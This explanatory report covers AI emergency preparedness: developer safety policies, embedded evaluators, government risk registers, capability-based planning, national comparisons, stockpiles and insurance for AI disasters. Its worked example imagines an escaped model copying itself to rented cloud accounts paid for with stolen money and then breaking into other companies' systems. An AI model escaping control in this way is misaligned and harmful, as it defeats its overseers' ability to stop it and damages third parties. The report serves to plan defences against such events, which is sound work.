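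Anthropic's conduct in this case doesn't fit well with the suspicion that it would bend the rule to avoid meeting it. In July 2026 it narrowed the threshold so that a steady or slowing pace of progress wouldn't count, even if AI was making that pace much faster than it would otherwise have been. Four months later it announced that it had met the narrower threshold. It could have waited, since most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in mid-July.

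Anthropic had also begun some of the measures the threshold calls for. By April it had launched several unconventional security research projects. In October, almost three months early, it finished an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself. The policy also calls for complete logs of critical development work, which investigators would need after an incident. AI would search these logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

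Announcing that the threshold has been met doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company has concluded crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it hasn't built yet, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and so whether the review is required.

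The EU code also requires forecasts. Developers have to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might pass it, so that the authorities can plan.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some independent evaluators now work within the developers they assess. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

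OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

For its review of the August risk report, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Such disclosures would make redaction less of a problem, because readers could at least tell which conclusions to treat with caution.

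Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for the formal reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on the goodwill of AI developers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic describes these reviews as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

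Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas a developer can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator. Evaluators also spend much of their time testing models rather than response plans. Monitoring is more closely related to preparedness than model testing is, because a company can't respond to an incident it hasn't noticed. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

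### Telling others how you would respond

Even if every developer had a good emergency plan, the plans might not be compatible. A developer might expect its cloud provider to cut off a runaway model, while the provider waits for the developer's instructions. In March 2026 Mengesha proposed a public Scenario Response Registry to expose such problems before an emergency.

A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses. The authority would compare the responses, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the responses, because they might help an attacker or a competitor.

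Mengesha thinks organisations that can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell each other what they would do if it happened. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stopped investing enough to avoid a catastrophe when they didn't know exactly where the danger point was.

For example, suppose ten organisations can each pay $10 million towards a shared defence, and each would lose $50 million in a disaster. If they know that the defence costs exactly $100 million and nine have paid, the tenth avoids a $50 million loss by paying $10 million. Now suppose the cost could be anything from $50 million to $150 million, with every amount equally likely. The tenth payment then raises the chance of success only from 40% to 50%. That increase is worth $5 million to the tenth organisation, which is less than the $10 million payment, so it doesn't pay.

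The registry would show each organisation what the others intended to do, but not how much protection was enough.

Companies also have reasons to stay vague. A published trigger limits what managers can do later, and a company may want to stay flexible when it negotiates with regulators. Mengesha therefore proposes rewarding good filings with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

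He admits that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparing. The panel might also choose the wrong scenarios. He still argues that it would be better to start an imperfect registry now than to wait for a perfect one. It could begin in one country with a few willing participants, and would include regular exercises even at that scale.

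### Plans that a company can rewrite

Developers have good reasons to keep their plans flexible. Anthropic's early policy required a round of tests every three months. The company found that this led staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and it extended the interval to six months in 2024. It has since concluded that a fixed list of safeguards for future models is too rigid, because nobody knows yet which tests or protections those models will need, and it now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

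Flexibility also makes it easier to drop a promise. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The original version included a promise to pause if the company couldn't implement the required measures in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

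METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic AI risks. He feared that without a clear threshold, danger could grow so gradually that no single step would cause alarm.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close. In the second, every rival with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one competitor has weak safety measures. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its managers when they would lose the most by pausing.

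Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it and others weakened it. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it required itself to disclose each redaction in a public risk report, but it also reduced who must receive the full report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

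The argument about careless rivals supports binding rules better than voluntary ones, because a law could hold every developer to the same standard. Anthropic accepts this and would like third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

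SB 53 makes it harder for developers to change a framework quietly, because they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But the explanation can come after the change. Anthropic's rules require board approval and a public record of what changed, yet a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. A month's notice before a change takes effect would still let the company revise its plan, and would give employees, evaluators and regulators time to object before a safeguard is removed.

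## What governments have planned and rehearsed

If a developer can't or won't stop a dangerous model, a government may be the only body with the legal power to step in. Governments already plan for floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics, so most of them would handle an AI emergency through systems built for other emergencies. In Britain, officials assess the most serious dangers in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publish a shorter version for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The latest public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on July 14.

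### How a risk register ranks threats

A lead government department is responsible for each risk. It writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that experts consider plausible, and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, an online guide to an earlier edition, gives an impact scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and five likelihood bands, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%.

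Officials lack the long records for AI harms that they have for floods. Suppose they compare a flood with an AI-enabled attack on the power grid. The flood has a 10% chance of happening within five years and would cost £2 billion, an expected loss of £200 million. The attack would cost £100 billion, but one expert puts its chance at 0.01% and another at 10%. Its expected loss is therefore either £10 million, far below the flood's, or £10 billion, far above it. A risk register plots likelihood and impact on a chart instead of multiplying them, but the attack would still land in either the lowest likelihood band or the second highest.

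Real experts disagree at least this much. The average estimates from Saeri and colleagues' survey would also put an AI catastrophe in the second-highest band. The sceptic David Thorstad's estimate, which is for the more extreme case of an existential catastrophe, would probably keep it off the register.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that Britain's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a given year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021. The Cabinet Office's July progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), gives the period as two to five years, so the two-year limit may no longer apply to every risk. A government needs to set some minimum likelihood because it can't prepare for every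 remote possibility, but experts disagree about whether the danger from AI falls above or below it.

Britain mostly treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers these risks separately from the National Risk Register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

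The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added seven risks. Defence Online (2026) links the update to AI, which is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and common. The additions the Cabinet Office lists include attacks on critical infrastructure, disruption to data infrastructure and interference in democratic processes, but not loss of control of AI. Some of this planning would still help in an AI incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which malware leaves a water company unable to monitor its own systems, and recovery takes months. Engineers would have to restore the water supply whether a person or an AI agent had launched the attack, but they could do so without knowing how to stop the agent from attacking another company.

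### The influenza precedent

Governments can rank risks correctly and still make the wrong preparations. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had identified roughly the right kind of disaster years before COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues blame the poor response on planners' failure to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

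Whether isolating sick people stops an outbreak depends partly on how many infections come from people without symptoms. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and a government isolates everyone as soon as they feel ill. If only 10% of infections come from people without symptoms, each case leads to 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If half do, each case leads to 1.5 new ones and the outbreak keeps growing, even if the government carries out the plan just as well.

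The Cabinet Office acknowledges that it based its worst-case scenario on influenza. Since the pandemic, it has improved its planning by widening it to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. It is also reviewing how it assesses risks in general, including whether to use several scenarios for each one, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

An AI plan could fail in the same way. Officials who prepare for a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen may have nothing ready for a model that escapes from its developer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted, so a government that prepares for only one is likely to have prepared for the wrong one.

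### Planning by capability

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts can't agree on the probabilities that planning normally uses. One response is to work out what a government would need to be able to do in many different disasters, rather than which disaster is most likely. Defence planners in the United States and flood planners in the Netherlands already work this way. Mengesha and colleagues proposed a version of this approach for AI in August 2026.

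The planners start with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions are whether a few organisations hold the technology, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the planners look for a scenario that fits each combination. If several fit, they choose the most severe.

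This procedure forces planners to consider cases they might otherwise ignore. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities based on them. The choice of questions can also introduce bias, but outsiders can at least see the questions.

A capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

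- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and its externalities, meaning the harm that using it would do, each from 1 to 3. Separate scores matter because a drastic measure can be both very effective and very damaging.

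### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, but they don't rate it. Suppose the model escapes on Monday and pays for cloud accounts with stolen money. It runs 10 copies that night, 100 on Tuesday and 1,000 on Wednesday, when it starts breaking into other companies' systems. One developer built the model, the harm is tangible and the model hasn't improved itself, so the scenario fits one of the eight combinations. Its severity is national rather than global.

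To decide when the government would act, raters using the proposed method look for the earliest moment when it needs the capability, knows that it does, and can reach the target. In this scenario, the need arises on Monday, but the government may not know. California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, so the developer might not have to report an escape that has hurt nobody. The developer calls the authorities on Tuesday morning anyway.

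Raters then ask whether the government could have the capability ready before delay makes it much less effective or more harmful. In this case the deadline is Wednesday. A legislature could hardly pass a law in one day letting officials order cloud providers to close accounts, so officials must already have that power. Raters might score three capabilities as follows.

| Capability | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities |
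|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Close the model's cloud accounts | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Switch off all of the provider's data centres | No | No | 3 | 3 |

Switching off every data centre would stop the model, but it would also cut off hospitals and banks. Closing the accounts instead would do less harm. A government's priorities determine which capabilities it should build. The next table applies the pilot study's five decision rules to the three capabilities.

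| Rule | What a capability needs | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, externalities of 1 or 2 | One agency in charge; closing accounts |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of 1 or 2 | Closing accounts |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, externalities of 1 | One agency in charge |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of 2 or 3 | One agency in charge; closing accounts |
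| Worst-case | Same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence | None |

A government would repeat this test for every scenario and count how often each capability passes. Capabilities that pass in most scenarios are worth funding early, especially if officials couldn't improvise them.

The method uses no explicit probabilities, but the mix of scenarios implicitly weights the results, as Mengesha and colleagues admit. For example, if a quarter of the scenarios concern loss of control, a capability that helps only with loss of control can pass in at most a quarter of them. They could add explicit weights, but they would then need the forecasts they set out to avoid.

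### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and they consider the results tentative. Three questions with two possible answers each, applied to four kinds of crisis, should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper lists the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

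The raters thought governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Existing institutions covered loss of control least. The gap between the capabilities the scenarios required and those a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. These differences are plausible because public health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist, while few officials have had to contain an escaped model.

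Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some of them might be no better prepared than one with none. If 12 essential capabilities each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be about 28%. But raters who call nearly everything essential may be cautious, and a real response can often limit the damage even when part of it fails.

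Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If this result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Good coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one, so mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios under that rule, while containing a deployed model passed in 32%.

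The scenarios also assume fairly rapid progress in AI. In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science described five possible futures for AI. Every scenario fits at least two of them, but only 14% fit the slowest, "Slow Burn". A minister who expects slow progress could reasonably give the results less weight.

### Britain, the United States, the European Union and China

These four governments have prepared in different ways, but none has published a plan as specific as the example, with named powers for cutting off an escaped model. The table gives "unknown" where public evidence doesn't settle the question.

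| | Plan that names AI | Who is responsible | Emergency powers | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Register treats AI as a chronic risk | A lead department for each risk, but no clear owner for AI crises | General law on civil emergencies, under review | Pandemic exercise held, home defence exercise planned |
| United States | 2025 policy to update incident-response plans | Several federal agencies | General laws, such as the Defense Production Act | Two on AI and cybersecurity in 2024 |
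| European Union | Code of practice for developers | European AI Office | Power to restrict or recall a model | Unknown |
| China | National emergency plan lists AI security | Internet regulator for public-facing AI services | General emergency law | Unknown |

China has gone furthest in naming AI as a possible cause of emergencies. Its February 2025 national emergency plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger that needs monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and set out steps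 for each phase of the response.

Despite the listing, the same paper describes China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks as underdeveloped. The guidelines cover cyberattacks and tampering with models, but China's rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

Britain has a strong general system for emergencies, but it is unclear who is responsible for AI crises. The Cabinet Office leads on crises that affect the whole country and runs the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests 23 kinds of emergency response against worst-case scenarios. In 2026, a dedicated team of critics challenged the assessment's results for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only working route to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the risk register lists AI as a chronic risk. But they found no body responsible for working out what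 AI crises would require across departments.

The United States has the most direct access to AI developers, because most of them are American. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report regularly on their safety tests and how they protect their models from theft. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. California now receives incident reports under its own law, but Winter and Bullock argue that state governments generally can't process detailed, sensitive information securely.

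The European Union relies more on regulation than on emergency planning. The AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order could stop sales in Europe, but it wouldn't switch off a copy running in Virginia. Britain would face the same obstacle. Mengesha and colleagues note that a government can more easily cut off computers on its own territory.

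### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the checklist for states published in November, makes a wider comparison of 24 countries, including Britain, the United States and China. It uses public evidence up to August 31, 2026. The organisation is based in China, and the assessment team works at Chinese institutions, though one of its three leaders is at the University of Cambridge. The team assessed France, Germany and Italy separately and counted EU law for each, but didn't assess the EU as a whole.

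Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They didn't combine these into an overall score. For responding to incidents, the tiers work like this:

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan that covers AI, a real AI incident handled since 2024, a review afterwards, and either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery |
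| A | A plan, a drill or a real incident, and at least one of coordination, review and recovery |
| B | A plan, and at least one of coordination, a drill and a real incident |
| C | A plan, a drill or a real incident |
| D | None of the three |

The assessment describes a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries assessed reached that level for monitoring risks, but only about 40% did for responding to incidents. About a quarter reached it for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% for exchanging warnings and holding exercises across borders.

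Even the 40% may be too high, because a country can reach the top tier for incident response without ever holding a drill if it has handled a real incident. That incident might have been minor, and handling it wouldn't show that the country could cope with a catastrophe. But a country that rehearses every month can't get above tier A if it has had no incident.

The method can also understate preparedness. Researchers counted rules and reporting channels only if they mentioned AI, so a country with excellent general cybersecurity laws gets no credit for them. They recorded "no" when they found no public evidence, which penalises countries that keep their preparations secret. High-income countries did better overall, perhaps partly because some of them publish more.

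### What exercises and gap studies can reveal

Britain's largest recent test of its emergency plans was Exercise PEGASUS, a simulated pandemic that the Cabinet Office describes as the biggest in the country's history. Over three main days, it involved government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, local emergency planners, businesses and charities. Early findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. Outsiders can't yet see what went wrong because the full report isn't public, but the government aims to publish it in the winter.

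PEGASUS would help doctors and local officials respond to an AI-enabled biological attack, though it wouldn't help anyone contain an escaped model. In a biological attack, their work would be much the same whether or not a model had helped design the pathogen.

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry for the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions as an imaginary event unfolds. CISA held a second exercise that autumn, and the two led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information. However, both exercises dealt with attacks on AI systems and similar security incidents, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

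Financial supervisors have run more demanding tests. In 2009 American officials estimated how 19 of the country's largest banks would fare in a deeper recession. They found that ten needed about $75 billion in additional capital, published each bank's results and required those ten to raise the money. AI supervisors could similarly ask every large cloud provider to show how quickly it could find and close 1,000 linked accounts, then give slow providers a deadline to improve. Simulating an AI model that evades capture is harder than adding up a bank's losses, but even a crude test could reveal basic failures, such as an emergency number that nobody answers at night.

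An AI emergency would probably cross borders, and few countries practise for that. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries tested how they would share information and move staff during an outbreak. The World Internet Conference suggests such exercises as a model for AI.

Researchers have also looked for gaps through written analysis. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues studied whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, outlined a plan for responding to loss of control over AI, and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a study of AI security incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think such work is detailed but covers too few kinds of crisis. Studies like these can identify a missing legal power or a task that no agency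 is responsible for, but they can't show whether two agencies assigned the same task would cooperate in an emergency.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a government has fixed the problems it found. The Cabinet Office keeps the assessment of its 23 capabilities internal, and has publicly mentioned "systemic findings" without describing them. It has begun to set up panels of independent experts to examine plans for the largest crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025. If the panels publish their conclusions, they will provide an outside check, which most emergency planning lacks.

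### Whether to build capacity early or wait for harm

Building all this costs money, and some of it would give governments new powers over a technology that nobody fully understands. Winter and Bullock want governments to start now but hold off on strict rules. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and secure channels for sharing information. They argue mainly that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure systems, while AI as important as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and nobody knows what it will be able to do. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may have to rush, and rushed rules could be both harsh and ineffective.

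In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues that the law should usually respond to harms after they occur. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and cites the printing press, comic books and elevators as examples. He thinks that lawmakers can't know enough to write good rules in advance, that large companies will shape whatever rules they write, and that rules become outdated faster than agencies can revise them. He argues that courts can already apply general principles, such as negligence and fraud, to whatever harm a new technology causes.

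The two sides agree that detailed early rules can quickly become outdated. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. They also discuss SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

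Dickinson's approach suits limited, reversible harms much better than it suits catastrophes. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the victim can sue for defamation, and the judge can consider what actually happened instead of what a legislature imagined beforehand. After a catastrophe, courts can't make a company pay more than it has or compensate people who are dead. Victims may also be unable to prove their case if nobody kept records.

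His strongest objections are to laws that make innovators ask permission, and much emergency planning doesn't require that. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check which contacts they already have with developers, suppliers and allies. They expect both steps to cost little, and choosing a lead institution wouldn't force any company to delay a product.

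Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost. But the same reasoning would support every proposal with a 5% chance of helping, and a government that can't fund them all would still have to choose among them.

History gives some support both to waiting for incidents and to preparing for them. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled about 10% of it within a day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts that no emergency team existed and the US government set up the first one afterwards. Someone who prefers to wait could argue that officials learned what they needed from the worm, with tolerable damage. But its author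 hadn't meant to cause harm, and the internet of 1988 didn't run hospitals or power grids.

Drafting agreements early can also make them easier to reach later. Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, a deal to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. Negotiators had a full draft ready years before governments were willing to sign, so they could move quickly once the politics changed. Chatham House wants similar drafts for AI. It also wants direct lines between governments, and teams of technical experts from allied countries who could help in a crisis.

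Chatham House's most contentious proposal is emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions. In the example of the escaped model, they might be able to close the cloud accounts on Tuesday instead of waiting for a new law. But a government could also declare an emergency for convenience, or use the powers against a company it disliked. Chatham House therefore calls for limits set by judges and strict transparency. A legislature could also require restrictions to end after a few days unless it voted to extend them.

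## Stockpiles, financial reserves and early repairs

Supplies and funds have to exist before the harm begins. A government can order a company to hand over its masks only if the company has some, and victims can be compensated only if someone has the money. Early repairs to software and encryption similarly cost money now and help only if an attack comes.

### When a reserve is worth holding

A reserve is worth holding if its yearly cost is lower than the yearly probability of needing it times the loss it would prevent. Suppose a stock of protective equipment costs $200 million a year and would prevent $20 billion of losses in an engineered pandemic. The stock is worth holding if the chance of such a pandemic is above 1% a year ($200 million divided by $20 billion).

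Planners can use this rule without agreeing on an exact probability. An expert who says 2% and another who says 20% should both support the purchase. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them put the chance below 1%.

The yearly cost depends on how fast the supplies decay. The $200 million might consist of $40 million for storage and $160 million a year to replace $800 million of masks that last five years. The loss avoided depends on how long it takes to get supplies after the emergency starts. Planners should count only the losses that factories couldn't prevent by speeding up production.

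| Situation | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Worth holding above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 million | $20 billion | 1% a year |
| Masks last eight years instead of five | $140 million | $20 billion | 0.7% |
| A quarter of the benefit is lost because masks have decayed | $200 million | $15 billion | 1.3% |
| Factories could avoid $12 billion without the stock | $200 million | $8 billion | 2.5% |

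A supply that works against several threats is easier to justify. If an engineered pandemic has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the stock of masks saves an expected $100 million, half its cost. If the same masks would also avoid $8 billion of losses in a natural pandemic, which has a 2% yearly chance, that adds $160 million. The stock is then worth buying, even though neither threat would justify it alone.

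Throwing away old masks doesn't show that buying them was a mistake, though critics of stockpiles often complain that supplies expire unused. With a 1% yearly chance of need, there is an 82% chance that nobody will use the stock in 20 years. Officials can reduce the waste by sending the oldest masks to hospitals for everyday use and replacing them with new ones.

Under this rule, the threshold is higher for a buyer who would bear only part of the loss. A company that expected to pay a tenth of the $20 billion would buy the masks only if it thought the yearly chance was above 10%. Governments and charities therefore have to pay for most supplies of this kind.

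### Medical supplies against engineered pandemics

The United States has kept a national stockpile of medical supplies since 1999. It includes enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, which the government bought mainly because it feared that terrorists or a hostile state would release the virus. The vaccine would work just as well if a terrorist had used an AI model to help make smallpox, but it would do little against a different virus.

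Masks protect against a wider range of pathogens, but the American stockpile was far too small when COVID-19 arrived. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air, and they replaced few of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million usable respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require as many as 3.5 billion.

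Stockpiled supplies may also work less well than expected or be unsuited to the next emergency. The British government had spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu by 2013. A 2014 review of the full trial data found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers defended the drug with evidence from patients in the 2009 pandemic. Whatever its value against influenza, Tamiflu did not help against the coronavirus that came next.

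Faster vaccine development could reduce the need to guess which pathogen will come. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. People would still need protection during those 100 days. If a country had 10 million essential workers and each used one disposable mask a day, it would need a billion masks. If the masks cost 50 cents each and lasted five years in storage, the stockpile would cost $100 million a year. One $30 reusable respirator per worker would cost $300 million in total, or $30 million a year if the respirators lasted ten years.

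AI could justify a larger stock of medical supplies if it makes an engineered pandemic more likely. It is unclear whether any government has bought more supplies for that reason. A separate stock for AI-designed pathogens would make little sense, because doctors and nurses need much the same equipment whether or not AI designed the pathogen.

### Money for the victims

An industry mutual, a catastrophe bond or a government backstop could provide money to people harmed by an AI disaster, for example if an AI agent crippled a power grid and a court found its developer liable for $10 billion. No such mutual, bond or backstop appears to exist yet specifically for AI harm.

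**An industry mutual** would pay claims after the grid failed, using its member developers' premiums, its capital and any reinsurance, up to the policy's limit. A $2 billion limit would cover a fifth of the damages.

Trout would base each member's premium on how risky it is and how much business it does, and would not let any member control the board. Rivals who agree on safety rules might worry about breaking competition law, but Trout points out that the US McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of it, provided the mutual doesn't arbitrarily exclude a developer.

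Another proposal, published by Lawfare, would make AI developers cover the damages from a disaster that the responsible developer couldn't pay. Developers would not pay anything in advance. If the damages were $10 billion and the responsible developer could pay only $4 billion, the others would cover the remaining $6 billion. Each company's share would depend on its risk, based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. American deposit insurance sets banks' contributions in a similar way. But a promise to pay later is less reliable than money set aside in advance, because an AI disaster could reduce the value of all AI companies just when they had to pay.

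**A catastrophe bond.** Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

1. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. AI developers pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon.
3. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
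4. If no disaster occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% a year to disasters and would want to earn 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The fund would cover at most 5% of the damage to the grid. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

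The bond is expensive by the decision rule. A developer would pay 10 to 14 cents a year for each dollar of cover, with a 2% chance of using it in a given year. Each dollar paid out would therefore have to prevent $5 to $7 of losses to justify the price. Quick payments might prevent that much if they stopped hospitals or suppliers from failing. Unlike a captive insurer, the bond would also bring in money from outside the AI industry.

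Somebody must also define the event that triggers payment. Basing payment on a court's award of damages would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an agent gaining control of more than a certain amount of computing power, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a case where such triggers didn't match actual losses. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which the money moves into a locked account when the measurable event occurs, and a court later decides whether to release it.

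ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* describes efforts to sell investors bonds that would cover data centres against fire, flooding and cyberattacks. The bonds would protect the data centres' owners, but wouldn't pay people harmed by the AI models run there.

Under a government backstop, private insurers would pay claims up to a threshold and the government would pay most of the rest, as Carpenter and colleagues describe for terrorism. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in yearly premiums might have to pay the first $200 million of its claims. If its claims came to $1.2 billion and the government paid 80% of the amount above $200 million, the government would pay $800 million and the insurer $400 million. The government could then recover some of its money through a surcharge on future insurance premiums.

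This kind of backstop pays only for losses that insurers have agreed to cover. If most policies excluded AI losses, the government would have few claims to share. The terrorism law therefore requires certain insurers to offer cover, and an AI version would probably have to do the same.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes raising money before a disaster by requiring developers to buy government protection against disasters that no private insurer could cover. Experts, including some who work for the developers, would estimate each company's risk through a survey designed to reward honest answers. If they put a company's yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion a year.

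Such fees would take a thousand years to pay for one disaster, ignoring interest, so their main use would be to make developers more careful. Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments already bear this risk without being paid for it, since they would probably step in after a major disaster.

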